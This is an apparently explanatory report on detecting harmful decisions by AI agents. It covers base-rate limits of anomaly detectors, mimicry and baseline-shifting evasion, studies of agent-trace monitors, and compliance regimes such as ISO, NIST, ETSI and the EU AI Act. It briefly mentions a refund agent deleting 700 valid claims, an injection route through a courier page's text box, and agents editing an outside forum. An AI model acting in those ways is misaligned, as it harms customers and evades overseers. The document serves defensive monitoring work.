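Researchers have adapted sequence methods to agents with varying levels of detail. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) reduces each step to one of four types (looking something up, planning, verifying and executing), so that a task becomes a short string of letters. These strings are easy to compare, but they don't distinguish paying a refund from deleting a claim, since both would count as executing. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) keeps more detail, including where each value in a tool call came from, and blocks any action that doesn't fit the patterns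 of earlier legitimate runs.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose one of the shop's 10,000 decisions today is harmful. A detector flags 90% of harmful decisions and 1% of harmless ones, which sounds good. Let H mean that a decision is harmful and A that it sets off an alert. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged decision is harmful:

P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) / [P(A | H) × P(H) + P(A | not H) × P(not H)]

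= 0.9 × 0.0001 / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999)

≈ 0.009

The detector flags 90% of harmful decisions and 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, with one harmful decision and 9,999 harmless ones, it produces 0.9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

For half of all alerts to be real, the number of false alerts has to equal the number of true ones. If f is the false-alarm rate,

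f × 9,999 = 0.9, so f ≈ 0.00009

or about 1 in 11,000. The detector would need a false-alarm rate 111 times lower than it has. Catching more of the harmful decisions would hardly help, since raising detection from 90% to 100% only raises the share of real alerts from 0.89% to 0.99%.

Axelsson made this argument for computer break-ins. He imagined a small office network that generates 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. He concluded that these systems are limited more by how well they suppress false alarms than by how well they recognise attacks.

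The numbers for his network were assumptions, though he thought them reasonable. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in workplaces such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most people would completely lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

The detector is still much more likely than a random check to find the harmful decision. A clerk can review 101 alerts in about the time she needs to review 100 randomly chosen decisions, but the alerts have a 90% chance of including the harmful decision, compared with 1% for the random sample. The detector is therefore useful for choosing what the clerk reads, as long as she still reads carefully after weeks of false alerts. It is poorly suited to blocking payments automatically, because it would hold up 100 harmless decisions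 a day to stop one harmful one.

The share of alerts that are real also depends heavily on how common harmful decisions are. With 50 harmful decisions a day, the same detector would produce 45 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so 31% of its alerts would be real.

### Why a campaign is easier to catch than a single decision

Axelsson acknowledged that his assumption of one affected event per attack might not suit anomaly detection, which often looks for a change in how a person behaves over many events. A detector has one chance to catch a fraudster who makes a single false claim, but if he makes several, it can combine the evidence from all of them.

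Suppose one customer in 10,000 is a fraudster whose claims are all false, and the rest are honest. If a detector flags 90% of false claims and 1% of honest ones, each alert on a customer's claims multiplies the odds that he is a fraudster by 90. The probability that he is a fraudster rises from 0.01% before any alert to 0.9% after one, 45% after two and 99% after three. This assumes that false alerts are independent, which they often aren't. An honest customer who lives in a block of flats where parcels keep disappearing may set off the detector every time he makes a claim.

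The shop could therefore wait for a second or third alert before it suspends an account. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. Waiting makes sense for £80 refunds but would be a mistake for an action that does all its damage at once, such as deleting a database.

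*Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (2026) tests whether software can detect tampering with a workflow, a reusable set of steps that agents share, by comparing the workflow with records of actual runs. Detection improved with more runs, because odd individual runs then mattered less. The improvement levelled off at around ten runs.

A fraudster can also spread claims over many accounts, so that no customer has more than one alert. Fifty false claims of £200 would still raise the shop's total on an average day from £60,000 to £70,000, past the £69,000 threshold. The fixed daily limit of £75,000 would not stop them.

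### When a fixed rule works better

A statistical detector would have detected little unusual in the Instagram takeovers, because users often forget their passwords and the attackers had faked their location. The system lacked a fixed rule to check the email address, which would have blocked all the takeovers, however normal the rest of the conversation looked.

If no legitimate reset ever goes to an unregistered address, a rule that refuses such resets has a false-alarm rate of zero, so it avoids the base-rate problem. Every alert is real, even when attacks are extremely rare. In practice, the rule will also refuse some legitimate users who have lost their old mailbox.

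Beznosov says that rules describing forbidden activity usually have very few false alarms but catch only known attacks. Somebody also has to update them. A stricter approach, which he calls specification-based detection, lists what a program may do and treats everything else as an attack. This can catch a new attack if it requires something that isn't on the list. The shop's rule that refunds go only to an account in the order record is of this kind, and it would stop payments to a criminal's account whether he used prompt injection or an unknown method.

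None of these rules catches the customer who has the headphones at home, because he asks for a permitted refund to his own account. Researchers suggested combining rules and anomaly detection as early as 1988, according to Axelsson. The shop could sensibly write rules for forbidden actions that are easy to describe and use statistics to detect abuse of permitted actions.

### Attacks that look like normal operation

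In their essay on Schneier on Security, Raghavan and Schneier doubt that statistics can do even this. They write that attackers of a language model use the same natural language as everyone else, whereas security engineers often assume that hostile code looks different from legitimate instructions. The attack is indistinguishable from normal operation "because it is normal operation". They compare it with autoimmune diseases, in which the body's defences can't tell its own cells from invaders.

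In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says that an outsider working through an AI agent might not behave very differently from a company's own agent pushing against its limits.

David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed in 2002 that attackers can imitate normal behaviour, which they called a mimicry attack. They studied a detector that learned which short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) a program normally makes. They took a known attack on a file-transfer server and inserted harmless system calls between the ones the attack needed, until it contained only sequences the detector would accept.

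Wagner and Soto's attacker had to disguise his actions because he wanted the server to do something it normally didn't do. A refund fraudster doesn't have to disguise the sequence of steps, because he wants the agent to read the order, check the courier's record and pay, just as it does for honest customers.

An attacker can also change the baseline. Axelsson warned that one might train a self-learning detector to treat the attacker's activity as normal. Suppose the shop compares each day's total with the average of the previous 30 days, and a group of fraudsters takes £200 more each day than the day before. The average also rises, lagging behind the fraud by only about £3,100, or one standard deviation. The detector might still raise an occasional alert on a day when honest refunds are also high. After 75 days the group is taking £15,000 a day, and the total reaches the fixed £75,000 limit.

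In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few companies used machine learning to find network intrusions despite extensive research on it. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. They added that mistakes do more harm in security than in areas such as product recommendations, and that network traffic varies so much that "normal" is hard to define. A detector may also flag unusual activity without helping anyone understand what it means, and researchers have little realistic data to test on. Sommer and Paxson thought the approach could still work, and advised researchers to aim at narrow, well-understood threats.

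### What totals and outcomes still reveal

Raghavan and Schneier's argument is strong for a single decision, since a false claim can match an honest one in every recorded detail. It is weaker for a campaign of false claims, because each one paid raises the shop's total payout, however honest it looks.

They can take it slowly. If a campaign adds £x a day and the daily total has a standard deviation of σ, then over n days the extra is nx, while the standard deviation of the sum grows only to σ√n. On average the extra passes three standard deviations when

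n = (3σ / x)²

With σ at £3,000, the shop detects a campaign of £10,000 a day on the first day, one of £2,000 a day after about 21 days, and one of £500 a day after about 324 days. Before detection, the £2,000-a-day campaign takes roughly £40,000 and the £500-a-day campaign £162,000, so a patient group takes more, though it has to wait most of a year. The calculation also assumes that average honest refunds stay constant, which is unlikely over 324 days that include Christmas.

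The shop can also monitor outcomes. If customers suddenly report twice as many missing parcels but the courier's losses elsewhere haven't changed, the shop has reason to investigate even if each claim looks honest. The same applies if customers who say their goods arrived broken are unusually reluctant to send back the pieces.

Comparisons with the past can't find harm that was already present when the baseline was measured. If ten of the 100 disputed missing-parcel claims each day were already false when the shop measured its baseline, ten false claims a day count as normal. To find them, the shop has to investigate a sample of ordinary claims.

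### Experiments on agents' traces

Since 2025, researchers have tested anomaly detectors on traces, the step-by-step records of what agents do. Many of these experiments concern silent failures, in which an agent doesn't complete its task and reports no error. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) assembled two labelled sets of 4,275 and 894 traces, because its researchers knew of no public data.

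In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that learns from normal traces which tools an agent uses, in what order and under what conditions. One of their test agents sends patients to hospital departments. If it sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the steps are in the normal order, but the conditions for choosing that department are not met. They collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for this agent, and the same numbers for an agent that handles purchase requests. In its best result on the hospital agent, the detector caught 96% of the abnormal traces, and 97% of its alerts were correct.

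The second figure depends on how many of the test cases were abnormal. The published results are consistent with a test set that was half abnormal and a false-alarm rate of about 3%. If the detector performed equally well at the shop, and one decision in 10,000 there were harmful, only 0.3% of its alerts would be correct. Liu and colleagues also tested it on an agent inside a technology company, where it caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the agent's sequence of steps. They don't report how many normal runs it flagged there.

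Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested several detectors on two public collections of agent sessions. Detectors given only the tools used, the length of the responses and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments did little better than chance. Detectors also given the content of the tool calls and responses did much better. So the attacks looked normal in form, as Raghavan and Schneier would expect, but often not in content. The attacks that were hardest to detect changed only a tool's input, such as one file name, and one detector caught just 37% of them.

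The better of Zavrak's two sets of results may overstate how well the detectors work. The normal sessions came from eight language models and the attacked ones from a single model, so a detector could have learned to recognise that model's style. He also found that scores rose sharply when the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data, so he kept the tasks separate for that collection.

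*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) reports a detector that caught 9 of 15 malicious workflows but also flagged 10 of 15 harmless ones. It classified querying a database, making a PDF and emailing the report as data theft. Most of the 80,851 training examples were attacks, and the detector had learned to treat almost any series of steps as suspicious.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 660 runs of a customer-service agent, only 64 of which succeeded. Their detector measures how far the model's internal activity is from its activity in successful runs. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of alerts would be correct if 5% of runs fail, and 6% if 1% fail. These figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures at that threshold. Naagarajan and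 Streif recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first.

The last column below shows how many false alerts each detector would produce at the shop if its false-alarm rate stayed the same:

| Experiment | Test data | Harmful or failed runs caught | False-alarm rate | False alerts per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Hospital agent | 96% | About 3% (implied) | About 330 |
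| Zavrak | RAS-Eval, 4,402 sessions | 93% | 7% | About 710 |
| Zavrak | ATBench, 999 sessions | 64% | 27% | About 2,740 |
| *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection* | 30 workflows | 60% | 67% | About 6,670 |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Customer-service agent | About 63% (implied) | 10% | About 1,000 |

All these rates are far above the 1 in 11,000 that the shop would need for half its alerts to be real. The shop could raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but it would miss more harmful decisions. *LumiMAS* (2025) leaves this trade-off to the user. The experiments cover different kinds of problem, so the table doesn't show which detector is best.

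Using a language model as the detector doesn't solve the problem either. Naagarajan and Streif used one to judge whether each run had succeeded, and it labeled 99% of them failures. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose models have difficulty distinguishing abnormal runs from normal ones. It instead trains a small model for the task on normal runs and deliberately damaged copies of them.

Anomaly detection works much better with labelled examples. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detection methods on agents solving escape-room-style puzzles, where software can check every step automatically. Each method's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method with full labels scored 0.88, the best trained only on normal steps 0.70, and the best with no training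 examples about 0.60. This supports Sommer and Paxson's view that machine learning is better at recognising familiar problems than new ones. A shop, for example, has labels only for the frauds it has already discovered.

### Baselines that don't last

Anomaly detection relies on normal behaviour staying roughly the same. Employees tend to work regular hours with the same few programs, but an agent may work all night and use dozens of services within seconds. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security executive at the vendor Exabeam argues that each agent needs its own baseline, which may change at any point.

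Ma and colleagues' results show how much normal error rates can change with a new model. DeepSeek-R1 always chose a valid next puzzle but got more than half of its clue-reading steps wrong. GPT-5.4 got fewer than 2% of those steps wrong but chose the wrong puzzle about a third of the time. If a company switched from one to the other, one type of error would almost disappear and the other would become common, so its old baseline would be useless for both.

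The people an agent talks to affect the baseline too. Naagarajan and Streif also tested a detector that compares a run's text with that of earlier successful runs. It scored 0.81, on the same scale as above, when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.55 when another model did. The detector based on internal activity still performed well when the customer changed, but the shop couldn't use it because it has no access to its model's internals. Even that detector's baseline doesn't carry over to a different agent, so each deployment needs its own measurements and regular checks.

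The threshold can be wrong as well as the baseline. In a simulation of 100 runs per agent, *Recursive Governance* (2026) found that a threshold set more than twice as high as it should have been produced only a mild warning about an agent that had drifted a long way. With the corrected threshold, the monitor raised its most serious warning for all seven drifting agents. The researchers had made large changes to these agents, and smaller ones would be harder to separate from ordinary variation.

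If the shop needs 30 days to measure a baseline and changes the model, the instructions or the refund policy every month, it will never have a valid baseline. It can reduce the problem by running 1,000 saved claims through the old and new versions before each release. If the old version grants refunds on 200 claims and the new one on 260, the increase comes from the new version, because the claims are the same, apart from some random variation that the shop can estimate by running the old version twice. Staff can read the claims on which the two versions disagree, decide whether the new refunds are right, and adjust the baseline before any customer is affected.

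## What compliance rules check about AI decisions

Compliance means having evidence that an organisation meets stated requirements, whether these come from a law, a standard or a contract. Several recent texts call for data-flow maps, logs or anomaly detection, so an auditor may now ask the shop about measures that it needs for its own protection anyway. What a certificate proves about the refund agent depends on which of these the auditor checked:

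- Existence: the shop has the control. The payment tool contains a £200 limit.
- Operation: the control worked over a period. From January to June, the tool sent every refund above £200 to staff.
- Soundness: the decisions were right. The shop owed its customers the refunds the agent paid, and didn't owe the ones it refused.

An auditor can confirm that the refund limit exists by trying a £201 refund once. To confirm that it was working throughout the six months, the auditor needs records from the whole period, because somebody could have switched it off in March. To judge whether the refund decisions were sound, the auditor needs the facts of individual cases, which the shop often lacks.

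A rule can also require an organisation to check its own decisions, as most rules on AI do. The auditor then looks at whether those checks exist and are carried out. If staff review 100 refunds a day, the auditor may ask for their review sheets without examining any of the refunds.

### ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. An organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls and reviews whether they work. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and an organisation may leave some out if it can justify doing so. One control is to monitor networks, systems and applications for anomalous behaviour and evaluate possible security incidents. Its purpose is to find such incidents, so a shop that counts only data breaches as incidents could meet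 it without looking at refund totals.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's assessment of a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. The security criteria include monitoring for anomalies that point to malicious acts, natural disasters or errors.

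A company can add an optional category to its SOC 2 report called processing integrity, which covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. This category comes closest to checking whether decisions are sound, but the accountant tests the controls meant to keep processing accurate, and measures accuracy against the company's own objectives. The accountant doesn't normally judge individual decisions, such as whether a shop owed someone £80.

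ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same management approach to AI. Under it, an organisation assesses how its AI systems could affect people. Its listed controls include recording the provenance of data, monitoring systems in operation, and keeping event logs at least while a system is in use. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI rather than the quality of any one system. Two shops could both hold it even if one's agent gets 99.5% of its decisions right and the other's gets 95%, as long as each had set a target, measured the result and acted on it.

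### NIST's draft profile

The clearest official wording on data flows and monitoring for AI comes from a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. It takes NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, and adds what is different about AI. Each outcome gets a proposed priority, with 1 the highest. These are the most relevant ones, with the priorities for securing an organisation's own AI systems:

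| Outcome | What the draft adds for AI | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-03: keep representations of authorised network communication and data flows | Separate internal traffic into human, automated and AI traffic, and external traffic into its own group. Track traffic around the sources of models and datasets | 1 |
| ID.AM-07: keep inventories of data and metadata | Maintain the provenance of AI datasets, because modified data could indicate poisoning | 1 |
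| DE.CM-01: monitor networks for harmful events | Log and monitor AI traffic separately, to show whether a person or an AI system caused an event | 2 |
| DE.CM-06: monitor outside service providers | Log requests, responses and metadata | 1 |
| DE.CM-09: monitor computers, software and their data | Monitor all internal AI systems for anomalous activity, including the actions they take | 1 |

In their draft, Megas and colleagues write that "new monitoring is needed to track actions taken by AI", because AI systems can create data and run their own code. They add that organisations may monitor inputs and outputs for adversarial inputs or anomalous behaviour. A security team that follows the draft would do much more than encrypt files and check passwords, so a simple contrast between compliance and monitoring is partly out of date.

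The draft still approaches decisions mainly through network traffic and computer activity. A map of network traffic would show that the courier's tracking page feeds the refund agent, but not that the page contains both a signed delivery status and a text box anyone can fill in. Monitoring AI traffic separately would show that the agent made a payment, but not that it paid because of a false claim. The draft comes closer to addressing whether decisions are sound when it advises on managing data throughout its life cycle. For systems that make automated decisions, it recommends ensuring data quality so that mistakes and bad data don't spread.

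NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026 and planned to publish a fuller public draft the same year. Its project page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new term covers whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, so the new name doesn't change what the profile covers.

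NIST may remove the priorities in the table. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from an April meeting, report that commenters wanted clearer definitions of the levels. NIST offered several options, including removing the priorities.

### NIST's control overlays

An auditor needs something more specific to check than an outcome, such as a setting or a log. NIST keeps a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and is writing "overlays" that select and adapt controls for different kinds of AI. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*.

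In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline covering predictive AI, such as models that forecast when equipment will need maintenance or screen job applicants. Under its control for real-time monitoring (SI-04(02)), automated tools track all activity associated with a deployed model and identify attempts at poisoning or evasion, as well as activity outside established parameters. Staff receive alerts according to severity. Another control (CM-04) extends the usual analysis of changes to cover the possibility that a minor change in configuration could significantly alter a model's behaviour. Under a third (SA-15(01)), an organisation isn't expected to deploy a model until the model meets the organisation's own quality metrics. NIST also proposes to include controls on event logging, provenance and fail-safe procedures.

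The outline recommends having software check incoming data for system commands, much as it checks for SQL injection. This may work for a model that reads temperatures from a pump. It would not transfer well to the refund agent, because David C's warning against treating prompt injection like SQL injection applies to any agent built on a language model.

NIST planned to publish the first overlay as a draft by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. The project page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists nothing newer than the January outline. The volume on agents is planned last, so the shop has no NIST overlay for the kind of system it uses.

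The overlays will also be voluntary, and NIST writes that organisations may borrow as many or as few suggestions as apply to them. Their stated aim is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, which is close to the traditional three goals of security. In the April slides, NIST expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any other software. That is probably right for permissions, configuration and logs, where many of the AI incidents of 2026 began, but it doesn't cover whether the agent was right to accept a customer's claim.

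### ETSI's baseline requirements

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), became a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. The standard covers generative AI, and its definition of an AI system includes systems that produce decisions. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

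ETSI's standard, which builds on the UK government's 2025 code of practice on AI security, has 13 principles that run from design to disposal. They include documenting data, models and prompts, and monitoring the system's behaviour. Under the UK code, operators log what the system and its users do. They then analyse the logs to check whether the model still produces the desired outputs, and to detect anomalies and unexpected behaviour over time, for example from drift or poisoning.

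The phrase "desired outputs" means that this security text also covers whether decisions are sound. If the refund agent followed an old policy, for example, it would no longer produce the desired outputs. The shop still has to decide which outputs it wants and how to measure whether it gets them, and an assessor would mostly check whether it had done so.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, but its main duties on monitoring apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A refund agent isn't on the high-risk list, but if the shop also used AI to assess the creditworthiness of EU customers who want to pay in instalments, that system would normally be high-risk.

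The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it:

- Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26): the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, in a way that helps people identify risks and monitor its operation. Provider and deployer must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.
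- Human oversight (Article 14): the people in charge must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance, and to override or stop it.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the system must achieve an appropriate level of each, and the provider must declare its accuracy in the instructions. It must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. The article names data poisoning and adversarial examples.
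- Monitoring by the deployer (Article 26): the deployer must monitor the system as the instructions describe. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend use.
- Monitoring after sale (Articles 72 and 73): the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

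Article 15 covers much of the second half of decision integrity, which is that no unauthorised party determined the decision. The articles on accuracy and monitoring cover some of the first half. These requirements are less demanding than they look. Declared accuracy is an average, so it can be high even if one particular trick fools the system every time. For most types of system, Article 12 doesn't specify whether a log entry must include the documents the model read. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, the provider assesses its own system without an outside auditor.

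The EU has also delayed the duties on high-risk systems. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

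The texts differ considerably in how far they reach:

| Text | Position in late 2026 | Do controls exist? | Did they operate over a period? | Were decisions sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | In use | Yes | Yes, by sampling | No |
| SOC 2 | In use | Yes | Type 2 only | Only through controls on accuracy, if the company adds them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | In use | Yes | Yes, by sampling | The organisation sets and measures its own targets |
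| NIST's profile and overlays | Drafts, voluntary | Yes, as guidance | Recommend continuous monitoring | Mainly through data quality and quality metrics |
| ETSI's standard | Adopted | Yes | Includes monitoring | Through the operator's own monitoring |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties postponed | Yes | Requires logs and monitoring | Through declared accuracy and incident reports |

### Bank supervision and model risk

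In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on the models that banks use, for instance to approve loans. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as a letter known as SR 11-7, defined model risk in terms of decisions, as the "potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs". This risk can arise without an attacker or a data breach, because a model can be wrong or a bank can use a good model for something it doesn't suit.

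The guidance divided validation, the work of checking a model, into three parts. First, reviewers independent of the model's developers examine whether its design and assumptions make sense. Second, ongoing monitoring includes comparing the model with alternatives and studying how often staff override it. Third, outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened.

Suppose the shop's credit model approves 1,000 customers for instalments and predicts that 4% will fail to pay. The expected number is 40, with a standard deviation of about 6 if customers default independently:

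√(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 6.2

If 70 customers default, the result is nearly five standard deviations too high, and the shop should stop relying on the model until it knows why. But outcomes analysis is incomplete because the shop never learns whether the people it refused would have paid, just as it never learns the truth about many missing parcels.

The supervisors replaced this guidance in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) superseded SR 11-7. The revision keeps validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis, but the OCC bulletin that announced it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The consultancy Patomak points out that the guidance still applies to other AI models. It therefore covers a bank's conventional credit score but would not cover an agent built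 on a language model that decided on the same loan.

The new guidance is also mild. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that failing to follow it won't by itself bring supervisory criticism, and the supervisors expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. One complaint in American Banker was that bankers would have to sort out many of the problems of agentic AI themselves.

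The supervisors' point about novelty is reasonable, since nobody can review the assumptions of a large language model the way a statistician reviews a credit score with twelve variables. But outcomes analysis, which is part of the older tradition, suits agents well because it doesn't require understanding the model. The shop can compare the refund agent's decisions with parcels that turn up later, goods that customers send back and refusals that staff reverse. A company can adopt this practice without waiting for a supervisor.

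### Whether compliance gives false assurance

An audit covers a past period, but an AI system's decisions can change as soon as its data do. Suppose the shop receives a clean SOC 2 report for the year to December. In February the supplier updates the model, and in March customers discover a wording that gets false claims paid. A business partner who reads the report in May learns that the £200 limit, the logins and the encryption worked last year. The partner doesn't learn that the shop is now losing £10,000 a day, which can happen even if all three controls still work.

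Audit sampling can also miss wrong decisions. Auditors often test an automated control only once, because unchanged code gives the same answer every time. If the payment tool blocks £201 once, it will do so again until somebody changes the code. One good decision by the refund agent is much weaker evidence about the next, which will depend on different text and partly on chance. If 0.5% of the agent's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 25 has only a 12% chance of containing a wrong one (1 − 0.995²⁵). For a 95% chance, the auditor needs to sample 598 decisions.

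A yearly audit of decisions is feasible, since reading 598 of them at two minutes each would take about 20 hours. It would find refunds that contradict the policy or the order record, but a two-minute review of the file would not show which customers have the headphones at home. By May, the audit would also be as out of date as any other.

Monitoring requirements can also produce false assurance, because an organisation can meet them with monitoring that nobody uses. At Knight Capital, an auditor with a checklist could have recorded that the system detected errors and emailed staff. The auditor would have learned that the emails were useless only by asking who read them and what that person was supposed to do next.

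These are good reasons not to treat a certificate as proof of sound decisions, but weaker reasons to dismiss compliance. A SOC 2 report lists the controls and the period it covers, so false assurance often comes from readers who assume it covers more. Checking whether a control exists also catches serious mistakes. In Meta's case, an auditor could have found the missing check with one test, by using his own email address to request a reset link for someone else's account. IBM's survey suggests that many companies would fail even this kind of check.

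Duties to log and report also let outsiders examine what a company would rather examine alone. Much of what the public knows about the Instagram takeovers, including when they began and how many people they affected, comes from data breach notices to state authorities. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed its agents' edits to the German coding forum only after outsiders had reported them. A customer, a court or a regulator can challenge a decision much more easily when the company had to keep a record of it.

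How much outsiders learn about an AI agent's mistake depends on which events must be reported. When the refund agent deleted 700 valid claims, it destroyed customers' personal data. Under UK data protection law, that can count as a personal data breach, which the shop would have to report within 72 hours unless it was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the agent had refused the same claims instead, the shop would owe its customers just as much but have no data breach to report.
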